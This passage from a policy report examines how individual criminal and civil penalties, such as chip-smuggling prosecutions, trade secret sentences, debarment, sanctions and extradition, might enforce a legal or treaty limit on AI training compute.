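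Super Micro's internal investigations suggest that it is risky to rely on companies to find their own offenders. In 2024 a board member reviewed 11 export transactions and found no evidence that anyone at the company had tried to evade export controls. Gerut points out that, if the indictment is right, the scheme was under way at the time. In August 2026 the company announced that a second investigation had found no evidence that current senior managers had known of the alleged smuggling, although Super Micro dismissed or disciplined some staff in sales, technical support and business development. That finding did not cover Liaw, who had already left.

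The table compares the five American cases. The amounts are not all measured the same way, and most of them are still allegations.

| Place | People charged | Amount | What reportedly reached China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampa | 4 | $3.89 million in payments from China | 400 A100 chips |
| Houston | 3, and Hao Global | At least $160 million in chips, including attempts | Some of the chips |
| Georgia | 3 | One order of $170 million and a later one | Nothing |
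| New York | 4 | $2.5 billion in servers sold to an intermediary | Servers worth $510 million |
| Los Angeles | 1 | More than $300 million in servers | Servers worth more than $300 million |

Other governments have brought cases. Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025 over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. In August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, indicted nine people and alleged that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's newer B300 chips had entered China.

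### Linwei Ding

The best-known case of AI trade secret theft is that of Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Ding copied text from internal documents into the notes application on a company laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft*, the files contained the designs of Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of chips into a supercomputer for training large models.

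During the same period, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another, Zhisuan. He told potential investors that he could adapt Google's designs to build an AI supercomputer. Ding downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023 and resigned within two weeks.

In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on 14 counts, one of trade secret theft and one of economic espionage for each of seven categories of secrets. Each theft count carried a maximum of 10 years in prison and each espionage count a maximum of 15, for a total of 175 years. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls.

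On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria set aside all seven espionage convictions. The difficulty was proving what Ding intended when he took the files. At an earlier hearing described in Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*, Chhabria noted that prosecutors had based the theft charges on uploads between May 2022 and April 2023, but their evidence that Ding meant to work with Chinese state bodies came from September and October 2023. He found it "very hard" to infer Ding's intent in April from what he did months later. The decision did not depend on whether China's government was involved in the theft, because Chhabria had ruled before the trial that the espionage law doesn't require a foreign government to sponsor or coordinate it, according to Courthouse News.

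Prosecutors replied that Ding could already have had the plan in May 2022. They also pointed to the download in December 2023, by which time his interest in state support was well documented. But Chhabria told them they had not argued to the jury that the download was itself a theft. Ding's lawyer said prosecutors could have fixed the problem "with a few sentences" at trial.

The judge was applying the ordinary rule of criminal law that the guilty mind has to exist at the time of the guilty act. The same rule would apply to a compute limit. A head of research who learned only after a training run had finished that it had exceeded the limit would not be guilty of a crime for the run itself, but could be for lying about it afterwards.

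On 1 September 2026, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay almost $190,000 in restitution to the victim, and a fine. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, gives the fine as $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives it as $25,000. The length of the prison sentence may matter more to Ding than the fine because he is a Chinese national, and American immigration law treats a theft offence as grounds for near-automatic deportation if the sentence is at least a year.

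The August ruling explains why Ding escaped the heavier charges but gives only a hint of why Judge Chhabria chose a one-year sentence for the thefts. Chhabria wrote that the evidence showed a theft that was "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, whereas the Justice Department had described a "calculated breach of trust" in January. He had doubts about the prosecution from early on, saying in April 2025 that he couldn't "shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a country other than China.

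Ding is appealing against the remaining convictions. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities connected with him.

### Maximum and actual sentences

Ding's sentence was about 1.4% of the 70-year maximum for the remaining counts. Other engineers who stole AI secrets have also received short terms.

Anthony Levandowski took files from Google's self-driving car project before leaving for Uber. Prosecutors charged him with 33 counts, and he pleaded guilty to one. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail* says that he was sentenced to 18 months and had to pay a $95,000 fine and about $756,000 in restitution. He never served the 18 months because President Trump pardoned him in January 2021. The executive in the earlier calculation, who counts on a pardon, could point to this case.

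Xiaolang Zhang, who stole trade secrets from Apple's self-driving car project, received a 120-day sentence. The court minutes in *United States v. Xiaolang Zhang* (2024) record that the judge granted a government request for a lower sentence under the rule that rewards defendants who substantially help prosecutors.

The table adds Chenguang Gong, an engineer who stole secrets about missile detection rather than AI, for comparison.

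| Person | Convictions for theft | Maximum | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding | 7, after a trial | 70 years | 1 year less a day |
| Anthony Levandowski | 1, after a guilty plea | 10 years | 18 months, then a pardon |
| Xiaolang Zhang | 1, after a guilty plea | 10 years | 120 days |
| Chenguang Gong (not AI) | 1, after a guilty plea | 10 years | 46 months |

The three AI sentences average about 11 months. In Garrett's data on corporate prosecutions, people who went to jail or prison received an average of 40 months. Chenguang Gong's 46-month sentence suggests that judges will impose longer terms for stealing technology with an obvious military use. In June 2026, however, an Israeli citizen who had conspired to steal semiconductor designs received only time served, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli citizen sentenced after pleading guilty in US trade secret case*.

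Actual sentences are far below the maximum partly because judges usually let sentences for closely related counts run at the same time, so Ding's seven counts were unlikely to mean seven consecutive terms. Federal guidelines also base the recommended sentence for theft largely on the victim's financial loss, which is hard to calculate for copied files because the owner still has the originals and the thief may not have had time to use the copies.

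Chip smugglers may receive longer sentences. The sentencing guidelines have long recommended about five to six and a half years for a first offender who evades national security export controls, or roughly four to five after a guilty plea. If a court decided that the chip rules were not national security controls under the guidelines, the recommendation would fall to less than two years. Judges also often depart from the guidelines. A plausible sentence for a broker who pleads guilty is therefore one to five years, well below the 20 years cited in headlines.

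### Whether these prosecutions deter anyone

The 20-year maximum sentence did not deter everyone. Prosecutors say several of the schemes began in 2023, within about a year of the first restrictions on AI chips. Few people in the trade could then have named anyone in prison for smuggling the chips, and the first widely reported American arrests came only in the second half of 2025. Most of the alleged conduct therefore took place when the maximum penalty was severe but the chance of arrest seemed small, conditions under which Nagin's research on street crime would predict weak deterrence.

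The recording of Sun and the hair dryer dates from 18 December 2025, a month after the Tampa arrests and ten days after the government announced Operation Gatekeeper. If the group had followed the news, it responded by hiding the evidence. But the servers had already gone to China, and people who have committed a 20-year offence have a strong reason to conceal it, so the episode doesn't show whether the arrests discouraged anyone from starting.

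A better test would compare the volume of smuggling before and after the arrests, but estimates are very rough. In 2025 Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled to China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. At an assumed $25,000 each, 140,000 chips would be worth $3.5 billion.

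Dennis calculates that the Tampa, Houston, New York and Los Angeles cases involved a total of about $974 million. If smuggling had continued at the median rate for two years, these cases would account for about 14% of its value. The true share could easily be half or twice that, and the cases include attempts that failed. The calculation below uses 14% as a stand-in for a broker's chance of conviction on a single order.

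Kelly's draft message in the Georgia case spoke of "millions of dollars in profits per order". Suppose a broker would make $5 million from an order and expects four years in prison if convicted. Then

expected prison time = 0.14 × 4 years = 0.56 years,

and the threat deters the broker only if avoiding a year in prison is worth more than about $8.9 million to them. Many people would take that risk once. But it accumulates, and a broker who fills ten such orders has a 78% chance of conviction (1 − 0.86¹⁰) if the risks are independent. Prosecution should therefore be better at ending smuggling careers than at preventing first offences. Smugglers who stop can also be replaced while the profits remain this high.

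The price Chinese buyers pay for smuggled chips might be a more useful measure of deterrence than the number of arrests. If brokers feared prison more, they would charge more for the risk, and the gap between the smuggled price and the legal price elsewhere should widen. Growing Chinese demand could also widen the gap, so researchers would have to account for it.

Even effective deterrence would leave lawful ways round the rules. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) describes a CBS News investigation into Chinese-owned companies based in the United States that obtained advanced Nvidia chips. Some then leased or sold them to companies in Southeast Asia. These deals don't prove smuggling, and a company that has found a legal route has no reason to fear prison. The government can close such a route only by changing the rules. In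 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced that exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need a licence unless the buyer had its headquarters in the United States. An exporter who lies about a buyer in Malaysia is now easier to catch, because the department has to examine the application before the chips leave.

### Prosecuting people while the rule changes

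The government has also weakened its own message about chip smuggling. It announced Operation Gatekeeper on 8 December 2025, and the US attorney in Houston warned that the country that controls these chips "will control the future". The same day, as Axios reported, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell H200 chips to China if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. H200s were among the chips that Hsu had admitted smuggling.

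The decision gave Hsu no defence, because the exports were unlicensed at the time. But it made the offence look less like a threat to national security and more like a failure to get permission and pay the government's share. That could weaken deterrence if, as the manager surveys suggest, legal threats work partly by persuading people that an act is wrong. A defence lawyer could also cite the decision to argue for a shorter sentence.

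On the other hand, legal sales should make smuggling less profitable, because a Chinese company that can buy H200s openly has less reason to pay a broker's premium. Easing the rule might have reduced H200 smuggling more than any prosecution did. It would not have reduced smuggling of the more powerful B200s and B300s, which remained restricted and feature in the New York and Taiwanese cases.

A compute limit would face the same tension. Regulators would probably raise it as safety methods improved, and a developer convicted over a run of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP might still be serving a sentence when runs of that size became legal. The legislature could reduce the damage by publishing the conditions for raising the limit in advance, so that a change would look planned rather than like an admission that the old limit had been pointless.

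Unlike most of these defendants, a frontier developer's staff would be using chips that their employer already owns or rents lawfully. The brokers had to acquire chips they were not entitled to export and move them across a border, which gave suppliers, shippers and customs officers a chance to notice. An illegal run at a developer may look like a legal one from outside the building, so investigators would need the compute records, and the people who keep them, much earlier than prosecutors needed Sun.

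## Debarment and other personal penalties short of prison

Debarment bans a person from holding certain posts or taking part in a regulated trade. It can last much longer than a prison term, which keeps an engineer away from AI chips only until release. The three sentences for stealing AI secrets averaged about 11 months. Governments can often impose debarment without a criminal conviction. They can also freeze a person's assets or take back their pay.

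### Who imposes each penalty, and on what proof

A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Most of the penalties below require only proof that the misconduct more likely than not happened, which is the civil standard, and some require less.

| Penalty | Who imposes it | What they must find | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer and director bar (US) | Usually a federal court, at the request of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Securities fraud and unfitness to serve, on the civil standard | Any, including life |
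| Director disqualification (UK) | A court, unless the director agrees to it | Usually unfit conduct, on the civil standard | Up to 15 years |
| Exclusion from public contracts (US) | A government agency | A conviction, or serious misconduct on the civil standard | Usually up to 3 years |
| Export denial order (US) | The Commerce Department | A conviction for certain crimes or, for a temporary order, a likely violation | Up to 10 years, or 180 days if temporary |
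| Financial sanctions (US) | The Treasury | Reason to believe that the person fits a presidential order | Until the Treasury lifts them |
| Recovery of pay | A court or the employer | Depends on the law; sometimes no personal fault | One payment |

An American officer and director bar covers only companies that file public reports with the SEC, so a barred founder could still run a privately owned AI developer. British disqualification covers private companies too. As *More than 1,000 company directors disqualified last year* explains, a disqualified person can't take part in forming, promoting or managing another company. Violating the ban is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. Neither penalty stops a person from working as an engineer.

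Disqualification is far more common in Britain than conviction. Mather counts 1,158 disqualifications in the year to March 2026, lasting 8.1 years on average (*What the latest Insolvency Service enforcement statistics show us*). The Insolvency Service (2026), the agency that investigates failed companies, secured convictions against only 77 people in the same year. However, about 90% of the disqualifications concerned insolvent or dissolved companies, and about two-thirds involved alleged abuse of Covid-19 support. The head of a rich AI developer would mount a much better defence. In the United States, the SEC obtained 119 officer and director bars in its 2025 fiscal year, according to JD Supra's *SEC FY 2025 Enforcement Results Reveal Changing Priorities*.

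An export denial order forbids a person to take part in any transaction covered by US export rules, and forbids everyone else to help them get American goods or technology. It is usually imposed in addition to a criminal sentence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* counts 29 orders that followed convictions. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Privileges Suspended for Smuggling Goods* describes nine people who received bans of five to ten years as well as prison terms of 18 to 78 months.

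The Commerce Department can also act before a trial. In April 2024 prosecutors charged Kirill Gordei, who ran a freight company in Florida, with illegally exporting goods to Russia. A court released Gordei to await trial. In February 2025 the department banned Gordei and six companies from the export trade for 180 days, effective immediately (Federal Register, 2025). The department had to show an "imminent violation", but this can mean one that is likely to happen at some point. Such an order wouldn't stop an American developer's training run at home, because that involves no exports, but it could cut off someone who needed American chips abroad.

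Financial sanctions freeze a person's property in the United States and forbid Americans to deal with that person. The Treasury can impose them without a trial, and courts rarely overturn its decisions. The Commerce Department keeps a similar trade blacklist, mostly of companies. In November 2026 it added Megaspeed, the Singapore company from the Super Micro case. *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that American companies now need a licence to sell it technology, although prosecutors have not charged it.

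Recovering pay can take away the money that made an offence attractive. Companies listed on American stock exchanges must recover bonuses that executives earned on the basis of wrong accounts, even if the executives weren't at fault, and may not indemnify them for the loss. An illegal training run wouldn't trigger that rule unless it also made the accounts wrong, so a compute law would need its own version, such as forfeiture of any shares an executive received in the year of the breach. The amounts would have to be large to deter a founder. Britain's 125 compensation orders and undertakings from company directors in 2025–26 averaged only about £36,000.

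### The Purdue executives

In 2007 three executives of the Purdue Frederick Company pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour over the marketing of OxyContin, an opioid painkiller. HHS-OIG, the inspector general's office at the US health department, names them as Michael Friedman, chief operating officer and later chief executive; Paul Goldenheim, chief scientific officer; and Howard Udell, general counsel. The company's employees had deliberately misled doctors by promoting OxyContin as less addictive and less open to abuse than other painkillers. The company pleaded guilty to a felony and paid about $600 million.

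The executives pleaded guilty under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, admitting that they had the power to prevent or promptly correct the false claims. FDA Law Blog's *D.C. Circuit Decides Case Involving Exclusion of Former Purdue Executives* (2012) notes that they did not admit to fraud or to intending to break the law, and that the government did not accuse them of either. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Friedman v. Sebelius* (2012), each received three years' probation, a $5,000 fine and 400 hours of community service. Together they also had to give up about $34.5 million in pay.

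A few months later, the health department excluded the executives from federal health programmes for 20 years. These programmes, which include Medicare and Medicaid, don't pay for anything an excluded person supplies, so few companies that depend on the programmes would hire such a person. The department cut the term to 15 years because the executives had helped the authorities fight OxyContin abuse. Its appeals board then cut it to 12, finding too little evidence that their offences had harmed patients.

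The executives sued the department, and in July 2012 the appeals court split two to one on both main questions. The first was whether the department could exclude them at all. The law allowed it to exclude people convicted of a misdemeanour "relating to fraud". Judge Ginsburg, joined on this point by Chief Judge Sentelle, held that a factual connection with fraud was enough, even though other employees had committed the fraud. Judge Williams thought that reading had no clear limit. He was especially troubled because exclusion would keep the three out of the industry where they had spent their careers.

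The executives also argued that it was unconstitutional to end someone's career without proof of a guilty mind. The court disagreed, because exclusion isn't a criminal punishment and the government may refuse to deal with senior officers who failed to prevent a fraud against it.

Ginsburg and Williams ruled for the executives on the length of the exclusion. The standard term was three years, and the longest the appeals board had previously approved under the same provision was four. The board had justified 12 years by citing cases that involved felonies or people jailed for Medicare fraud. The court sent the case back for the department to explain its decision, but did not say that 12 years was too long. Sentelle would have upheld the full term. By then the executives had already been excluded for longer than the standard three years, and Udell died in 2013.

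The penalty did not apply to the members of the Sackler family who owned the business. The department excluded Purdue Frederick for 25 years, but Purdue Pharma, a related company they also owned, signed a five-year compliance agreement and went on selling OxyContin. In a later settlement, the Department of Justice alleged that members of the family had knowingly caused false claims for OxyContin to reach federal health programmes between 2013 and 2018. The family did not admit liability, but if the allegation is true, removing three executives did not stop the owners from breaking the law.

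### Compared with prison

A ban can be a stronger deterrent than prison because it is easier to impose. Suppose inspectors detect 30% of breaches of a compute limit. In those cases, prosecutors can convict the executive 20% of the time, while a regulator using the civil standard can impose a ban 60% of the time. For a four-year sentence and a ten-year ban,

expected prison time = 0.3 × 0.2 × 4 = 0.24 years,

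expected time under a ban = 0.3 × 0.6 × 10 = 1.8 years.

The ban is the stronger deterrent if the executive considers a year of it more than about 13% as bad as a year in prison. The state can also threaten both.

Bans can be slow to impose. The SEC says fraud cases often take two years or more to produce results (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025*, 2026). To stop a training run that lasts a few months, a regulator needs a power like the one the Commerce Department used against Gordei, which lets it act before hearing the full case.

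Requiring weaker proof means that more innocent people are punished. If the evidence made each of ten executives 70% likely to be guilty, a regulator could ban all ten, about three of them wrongly, while a criminal court should convict none. A regulator can lift a mistaken ban and compensate the person for lost pay, but three years away from AI research could do lasting damage to a career. A penalty imposed without proof of knowledge can also last much longer than the criminal sentence, as in the Purdue case, so a legislature should set the maximum length itself.

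### Why a ban would hurt a researcher more than a founder

A ban stops a researcher whose main ambition is to build frontier AI from doing the work they broke the law to do. They couldn't continue it at home, because frontier training needs thousands of chips that only a few companies have. The field also moves so fast that after five years away they might be too far behind to become a leading researcher again.

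A ban would also change the choice facing an engineer who receives an illegal order. Without a ban, the engineer weighs a few expected months in prison against the near-certain loss of a job. If obeying could also lead to a ban, the engineer would risk being shut out of the whole field to keep that job, so refusing would look much safer. But a researcher who thought this run would decide the future might not care about being banned afterwards.

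A founder who loses their job can still control the company through their shares. If a founder owns 15% of the shares, each carrying ten votes, and everyone else's shares carry one, the founder has 64% of the votes (150 ÷ 235), enough to choose directors who will appoint a loyal chief executive. In 2018 the SEC asked a court to bar Elon Musk from running any listed company, over his tweets about taking Tesla private. Musk settled by giving up the chairman's post for three years, but he remained chief executive and the largest shareholder.

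Rules based on ownership can miss this kind of control. Treasury sanctions automatically extend to companies in which sanctioned people own at least 50%, so they wouldn't automatically cover a company whose sanctioned founder has 15% of the shares and 64% of the votes. Denial orders are more flexible because the Commerce Department can extend them to people and companies linked to the banned person by ownership, control or a position of responsibility (O'Kane, 2025, *US issues 10 export denial orders following export control convictions*).

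### A ban on frontier training

The Sanders-Casar bill would imprison people and dissolve companies, but the summary from the Office of Senator Sanders lists no ban on working in AI. If a court dissolved a developer, its engineers who avoided prison could join a competitor. The closest current measure is an export rule. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Commerce Department says it will consider blacklisting foreign persons involved in evading its chip controls, or temporarily cutting them off from exports. That would restrict their access to American chips but wouldn't stop them from helping someone else train a model.

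A ban designed for AI could work alongside the draft compute offence, under which developers must declare any run above 10²⁴ FLOP and may not exceed 10²⁵.

1. A banned person may not direct, work on or privately advise on any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, or on smaller experiments meant to prepare for one. They may still publish research and work on other software.
2. An independent trustee votes any shares they hold in a company that trains models above the threshold. They keep the shares' value but may not instruct the trustee.
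3. A tribunal independent of the regulator imposes the ban, on the civil standard. The maximum is ten years for someone who knowingly or recklessly took part in a breach, and three for someone who signed a compute declaration or was the named officer and did not take reasonable steps to prevent it.
4. The regulator may suspend a person immediately if it has strong evidence that they are taking part in an illegal run. The tribunal must hear the case within two weeks.
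5. Breaking the ban, or knowingly helping someone to break it, is a crime with a maximum of two years in prison.

In the split training run, the research head and the run leader would each face a ban of up to ten years, though the tribunal could shorten the run leader's ban in return for early evidence. A criminal court would probably need a witness to convict the chief executive, but the tribunal might decide from the three budgets alone that the chief executive was more likely than not aware of the risk. The compliance officer, who never checked the settings files, would face a ban of up to three years. The cluster engineer did nothing that would justify a ban.

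Few companies can train models this large, so the regulator could require each of them to check a public register before giving anyone access to its chips, code or parameters. Inspectors could compare the register with payrolls and access logs. These checks would miss a banned researcher who used a colleague's account, told a colleague what to type, or instructed AI agents through somebody else. But a researcher who is still doing the work has to deal with many people. If 15 colleagues know, and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 54% (1 − 0.95¹⁵).

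A founder who gives orders privately to a loyal chief executive is much harder to catch. If only two people know, the same calculation gives a 10% chance of a report. The trustee would prevent the founder from dismissing a chief executive who stopped obeying, but the chief executive might still obey out of loyalty. Investigators could look for decisions that the company's own records don't explain, and for payments or promises between the two. If the founder still controlled the company in practice, the regulator might have to make the founder sell their shares, which would require a much stronger case than a temporary ban.

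## Reaching people in other countries

A founder who expects a ban or a prison sentence can leave the country. Police can't make arrests in another country, and a treaty has no police of its own, so an AI treaty would have to rely on its members' criminal law. Each member would have to make the forbidden act a crime on its own territory and, usually, when its citizens commit it abroad. It would also have to promise to prosecute suspects or extradite them (hand them over to another country for trial).

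### From a treaty to a criminal charge

The Chemical Weapons Convention, whose broad wording led to the Bond case, shows how slowly treaty duties become criminal law. Article VII requires every member to pass criminal laws and apply them to its citizens anywhere in the world. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the treaty and tracks compliance. According to its *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025), 166 of the 193 members had reported passing laws by July 2025, 28 years after the treaty took effect, but only 130 had laws covering all the basic requirements.

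Countries have also taken time to extend their laws to citizens abroad. In the treaty's early years, the OPCW found that only 18 of the national laws it had reviewed did so. By 2013, 122 members reported such laws, and by 2025 the number had risen only to 132, plus nine with partial coverage. These figures rely on what governments report and don't show whether anyone enforces the laws.

Updating a treaty's rules is slower still. A change to the list of the most strictly controlled chemicals took effect in June 2020. Five years later, the OPCW could confirm that the change applied in the national law of only 82 members. A compute limit would probably change more often. If a treaty lowered its limit from 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a training run of 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could be a crime in some member countries and legal in others for years. Members could avoid this by writing laws that refer to whatever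 limit the treaty currently sets, but some constitutions may not let an international body change what counts as a crime.

The United Nations' *Convention against Torture and Other Cruel, Inhuman or Degrading Treatment or Punishment* (1984) requires a member that finds a suspected torturer on its territory to extradite them or submit the case to its own prosecutors, even if the suspect is a foreigner and the torture took place elsewhere. The member must detain the suspect, or otherwise make sure they stay, if the evidence justifies it. The prosecutors must treat the case like any other serious crime, so they can still drop it if it is weak. The Chemical Weapons Convention doesn't require a member to prosecute a foreigner who made weapons elsewhere and then arrived on its territory.

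A government can stall even then. Hissène Habré, a former president of Chad, fled to Senegal in 1990. Belgium asked for his extradition and eventually sued Senegal at the International Court of Justice. In 2012 the court ordered Senegal to prosecute Habré without further delay if it did not extradite him. A special court there convicted him in 2016.

### Where extradition fails

Dual criminality, the rule that the conduct must be a crime in both countries, can defeat an extradition request even when both have joined the treaty. British police arrested Augusto Pinochet, Chile's former military ruler, in London in 1998 at Spain's request. Britain's highest court ruled that he could be extradited for torture abroad only if it took place after Britain made such torture a crime in 1988. This excluded most of the charges, which concerned earlier events. Britain later sent Pinochet home because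 of his poor health. An engineer who broke a compute limit could similarly avoid extradition from a country that had signed the treaty but not yet passed a law making the violation a crime.

A shared definition of the offence would prevent this problem for later breaches. The United Nations convention against torture also makes torture an extraditable offence under every existing extradition treaty between its members. A member that extradites only under a treaty may use the convention as that treaty.

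Many countries, including China, refuse to extradite their own citizens. Their promise to prosecute instead means little if the government wants the model. Other suspects stay where prosecutors can't reach them, as Steven Chang of the Super Micro case has done in Taiwan. A founder who does this can't safely visit investors, customers or family abroad, but many people would prefer that to prison.

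A developer could also move to a country outside the agreement. Criminal laws that cover citizens abroad would still apply to much of its staff, but not to foreigners it hired there or to a founder who had changed nationality. Members could close part of this gap by applying these laws to anyone who had been their citizen or resident in the five years before the run. The draft AI treaty leaves punishment to each member, so whether such a founder could be charged would depend on which members had done this.

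### Meng Wanzhou

The Meng Wanzhou case shows what can happen when a government pursues a powerful company's executive through a third country. Meng is the chief financial officer of the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei and the daughter of its founder. In 2013, after press reports linked Huawei to Skycom, a company operating in Iran, she met an HSBC executive in Hong Kong. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Huawei CFO Wanzhou Meng Admits to Misleading Global Financial Institution* says she called Skycom a "business partner", although Huawei controlled it. Between 2010 and 2014, Skycom made about $100 million in dollar transactions through the bank, some of which broke U.S. sanctions on Iran.

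American prosecutors charged Meng with bank fraud, wire fraud and conspiracy to commit both. On 1 December 2018, Canadian authorities arrested her at Vancouver airport on her way from Hong Kong to Mexico. Nine days later, China detained two Canadians, Michael Kovrig and Michael Spavor. *Huawei's Meng Wanzhou Released to China After Entering into Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2022) calls the detentions apparent retribution. Meng lived under house arrest in her Vancouver mansion, while Kovrig and Spavor were imprisoned in much harsher conditions. In August 2021, a Chinese court sentenced Spavor to 11 years for espionage.

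Meng's lawyers said that the case was political, and President Trump helped their argument by suggesting that he might drop the case in return for a trade deal. They also argued that the case failed the test of dual criminality. *Canadian Judge Dismisses Meng Wanzhou’s Application to End Extradition Hearings* (Lim, 2020) explains that fraud in Canada requires dishonesty that causes a loss or the risk of one. Canada had no comparable sanctions on Iran, so the lawyers argued that the same lie told to a bank there would have put the bank at no risk. In May 2020 a Canadian judge, Heather Holmes, rejected this argument. She held that the court could consider American sanctions to understand why the lie had put HSBC at risk.

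Holmes recognised that this reasoning could go too far. According to National Magazine's *Extradition ruling almost certain to be challenged*, she considered whether a lie that mattered only because of a foreign slavery law could count as fraud. She answered that American sanctions were not nearly so contrary to Canadian values, and that the justice minister must in any case refuse an "unjust or oppressive" extradition. Lawyers disagreed about the ruling. One told CJME, a Canadian radio station, that a narrower test would make it harder for Canada both to extradite suspects and to obtain them from abroad. Another, Gary Botting, thought Holmes had created a "hybrid" test that imported only some of the foreign context.

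The ruling suggests that prosecutors enforcing a compute limit should seek extradition for lying about an illegal training run as well as for the run itself, because most countries punish fraud but few may have a compute limit. A false declaration that misleads only a regulator, however, might not put anyone at risk of a loss. Prosecutors would have a better case if the developer had also lied to a cloud company that could be fined for hosting the run, because the lie would then have put that company at risk of a loss, as it did HSBC.

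The Canadian court never made a final decision. On 24 September 2021 Meng pleaded not guilty but signed a deferred prosecution agreement, in which she accepted a statement of facts confirming that she had misled the bank. The United States withdrew its extradition request and she flew home. China immediately released Kovrig and Spavor. It also allowed two American siblings it had kept in the country since 2018 to leave. The US government denied any link between the agreement and the releases. A judge permanently dismissed the charges in December 2022, according to Fox Business' *US judge dismisses indictment against Huawei CFO that strained relations with China*.

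Meng's extradition case lasted 1,028 days and ended without a ruling on whether to surrender her. The illegal 35-day training run in the earlier example could have finished 29 times in that period. Extradition is therefore too slow to stop a training run, though it may punish someone for one afterward.

The arrest did help prosecutors against Huawei, because Meng's agreement let them use her statement at the company's trial. Law360's *USA v. Huawei Technologies Co., LTD* reports that a prosecutor told jurors in September 2026 that a top executive's deal with the government, presumably Meng's, would seal the company's fate. In November the jury convicted Huawei and three subsidiaries on 10 of 12 counts, as Betz (2026) reports in *Federal jury convicts Huawei of stealing US trade secrets, violating Iran sanctions*. The jury acquitted Huawei of conspiring to engage in racketeering and to obstruct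 justice. Huawei says the remaining charges have no merit, and it is due to be sentenced in September 2027, according to The Dispute Index's *Huawei's US conviction* (2026).

The Huawei executive went free and the company will probably pay a fine, which is the reverse of what supporters of individual liability want. Ganglani (2026) reports in *Huawei convicted on 10 counts in U.S. trial* that the verdict is unlikely to slow the company, which has kept growing through years of sanctions.

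An arrest under a treaty limiting compute might provoke less retaliation than Meng's did. China had never agreed to American sanctions on Iran, but as a treaty member it would have accepted the compute limit. It could also avoid a foreign trial by prosecuting an accused executive at home. But a government that wanted its leading developer to win might still detain foreigners in retaliation, and other members would have to decide whether to risk their own citizens' freedom for one arrest.

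### Acting on a government's orders

If a government that has joined the treaty secretly orders a developer to exceed the limit, the developer's executives have little to fear at home, because the prosecutors work for the same government. A court abroad might not excuse them for following the order. Under the United Nations Convention against Torture, neither a superior's order nor a war or other emergency can justify torture.

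The International Criminal Court tries people for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. It can excuse a war crime committed under orders if the accused had a legal duty to obey and did not know that the order was unlawful, and if the order was not obviously unlawful. Engineers could use such a defence quite often, because an illegal training run of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP doesn't look obviously worse than a legal one of 9.6 × 10²⁴. A compute treaty should therefore deny the defence to anyone who knew that the run would break the limit, but let judges shorten the sentence of someone who obeyed under threat. Member states could also offer asylum to engineers who refuse a state's order to break the limit, since they may face prison at home.

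Official immunity is a separate obstacle. A serving head of state, head of government or foreign minister can't face trial in another country's courts, whatever the crime. Other officials are generally immune only for official acts, but they keep this protection after leaving office. In Pinochet's case, British judges held that this immunity did not cover torture by a former head of state, because Britain, Spain and Chile had all joined the torture convention.

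A private company's executive normally has neither kind of immunity. When WhatsApp sued NSO Group, an Israeli spyware company, NSO claimed immunity on the grounds that it was acting for foreign governments. An American appeals court rejected the claim in 2021. That was a civil case against a company, but it suggests that private contractors don't get immunity just by working for a government. An engineer employed at a state laboratory would have a much stronger claim. Unless the treaty removed immunity for serious breaches, a government could protect its AI researchers by moving them from a company to a ministry.

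A pardon protects less than immunity does. It binds only the courts of the government that grants it, so a pardoned executive could still be arrested while traveling abroad. An American president also can't pardon crimes under state law. But the executive in the earlier calculation, who saw a 50% chance of a pardon, would be right to rely on that chance if they stayed in the country. A treaty could not forbid American presidents to grant pardons, because the US Constitution gives them that power.

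### What an international tribunal would need

An international court could try people whose own governments protect them, but only if its founding treaty defined the crime and removed official immunity. The court would also need authority over the accused, which usually comes from the country where the crime took place or the country whose citizen committed it. Since the court has no police, some government would have to make the arrest.

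The rules of the International Criminal Court (ICC) already deny immunity to officials, but they don't mention AI or cover companies. The United States and China have not joined the court. The UN Security Council can refer cases involving countries that haven't joined, but either country could veto a referral. Adding a crime is slow. The court's members listed aggression as a crime in 1998, agreed on a definition in 2010 and let the court start hearing cases in 2018. A warrant also doesn't guarantee an arrest. Mongolia, a member of the court, was obliged to arrest Vladimir Putin on an ICC warrant for war crimes when he visited in 2024, but it did not.

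### Whether a grave breach should be an international crime

The philosopher Catriona McKinnon (2017) proposed an international crime of "postericide", defined as intentional or reckless conduct fit to bring about human extinction. Climate change is central to her work, but the definition could also cover someone who recklessly built an AI system capable of killing everyone. Postericide would be a poor basis for prosecuting someone over a training run, because experts disagree about which systems have that capability. A large, secret breach of an agreed limit would be much easier to prove.

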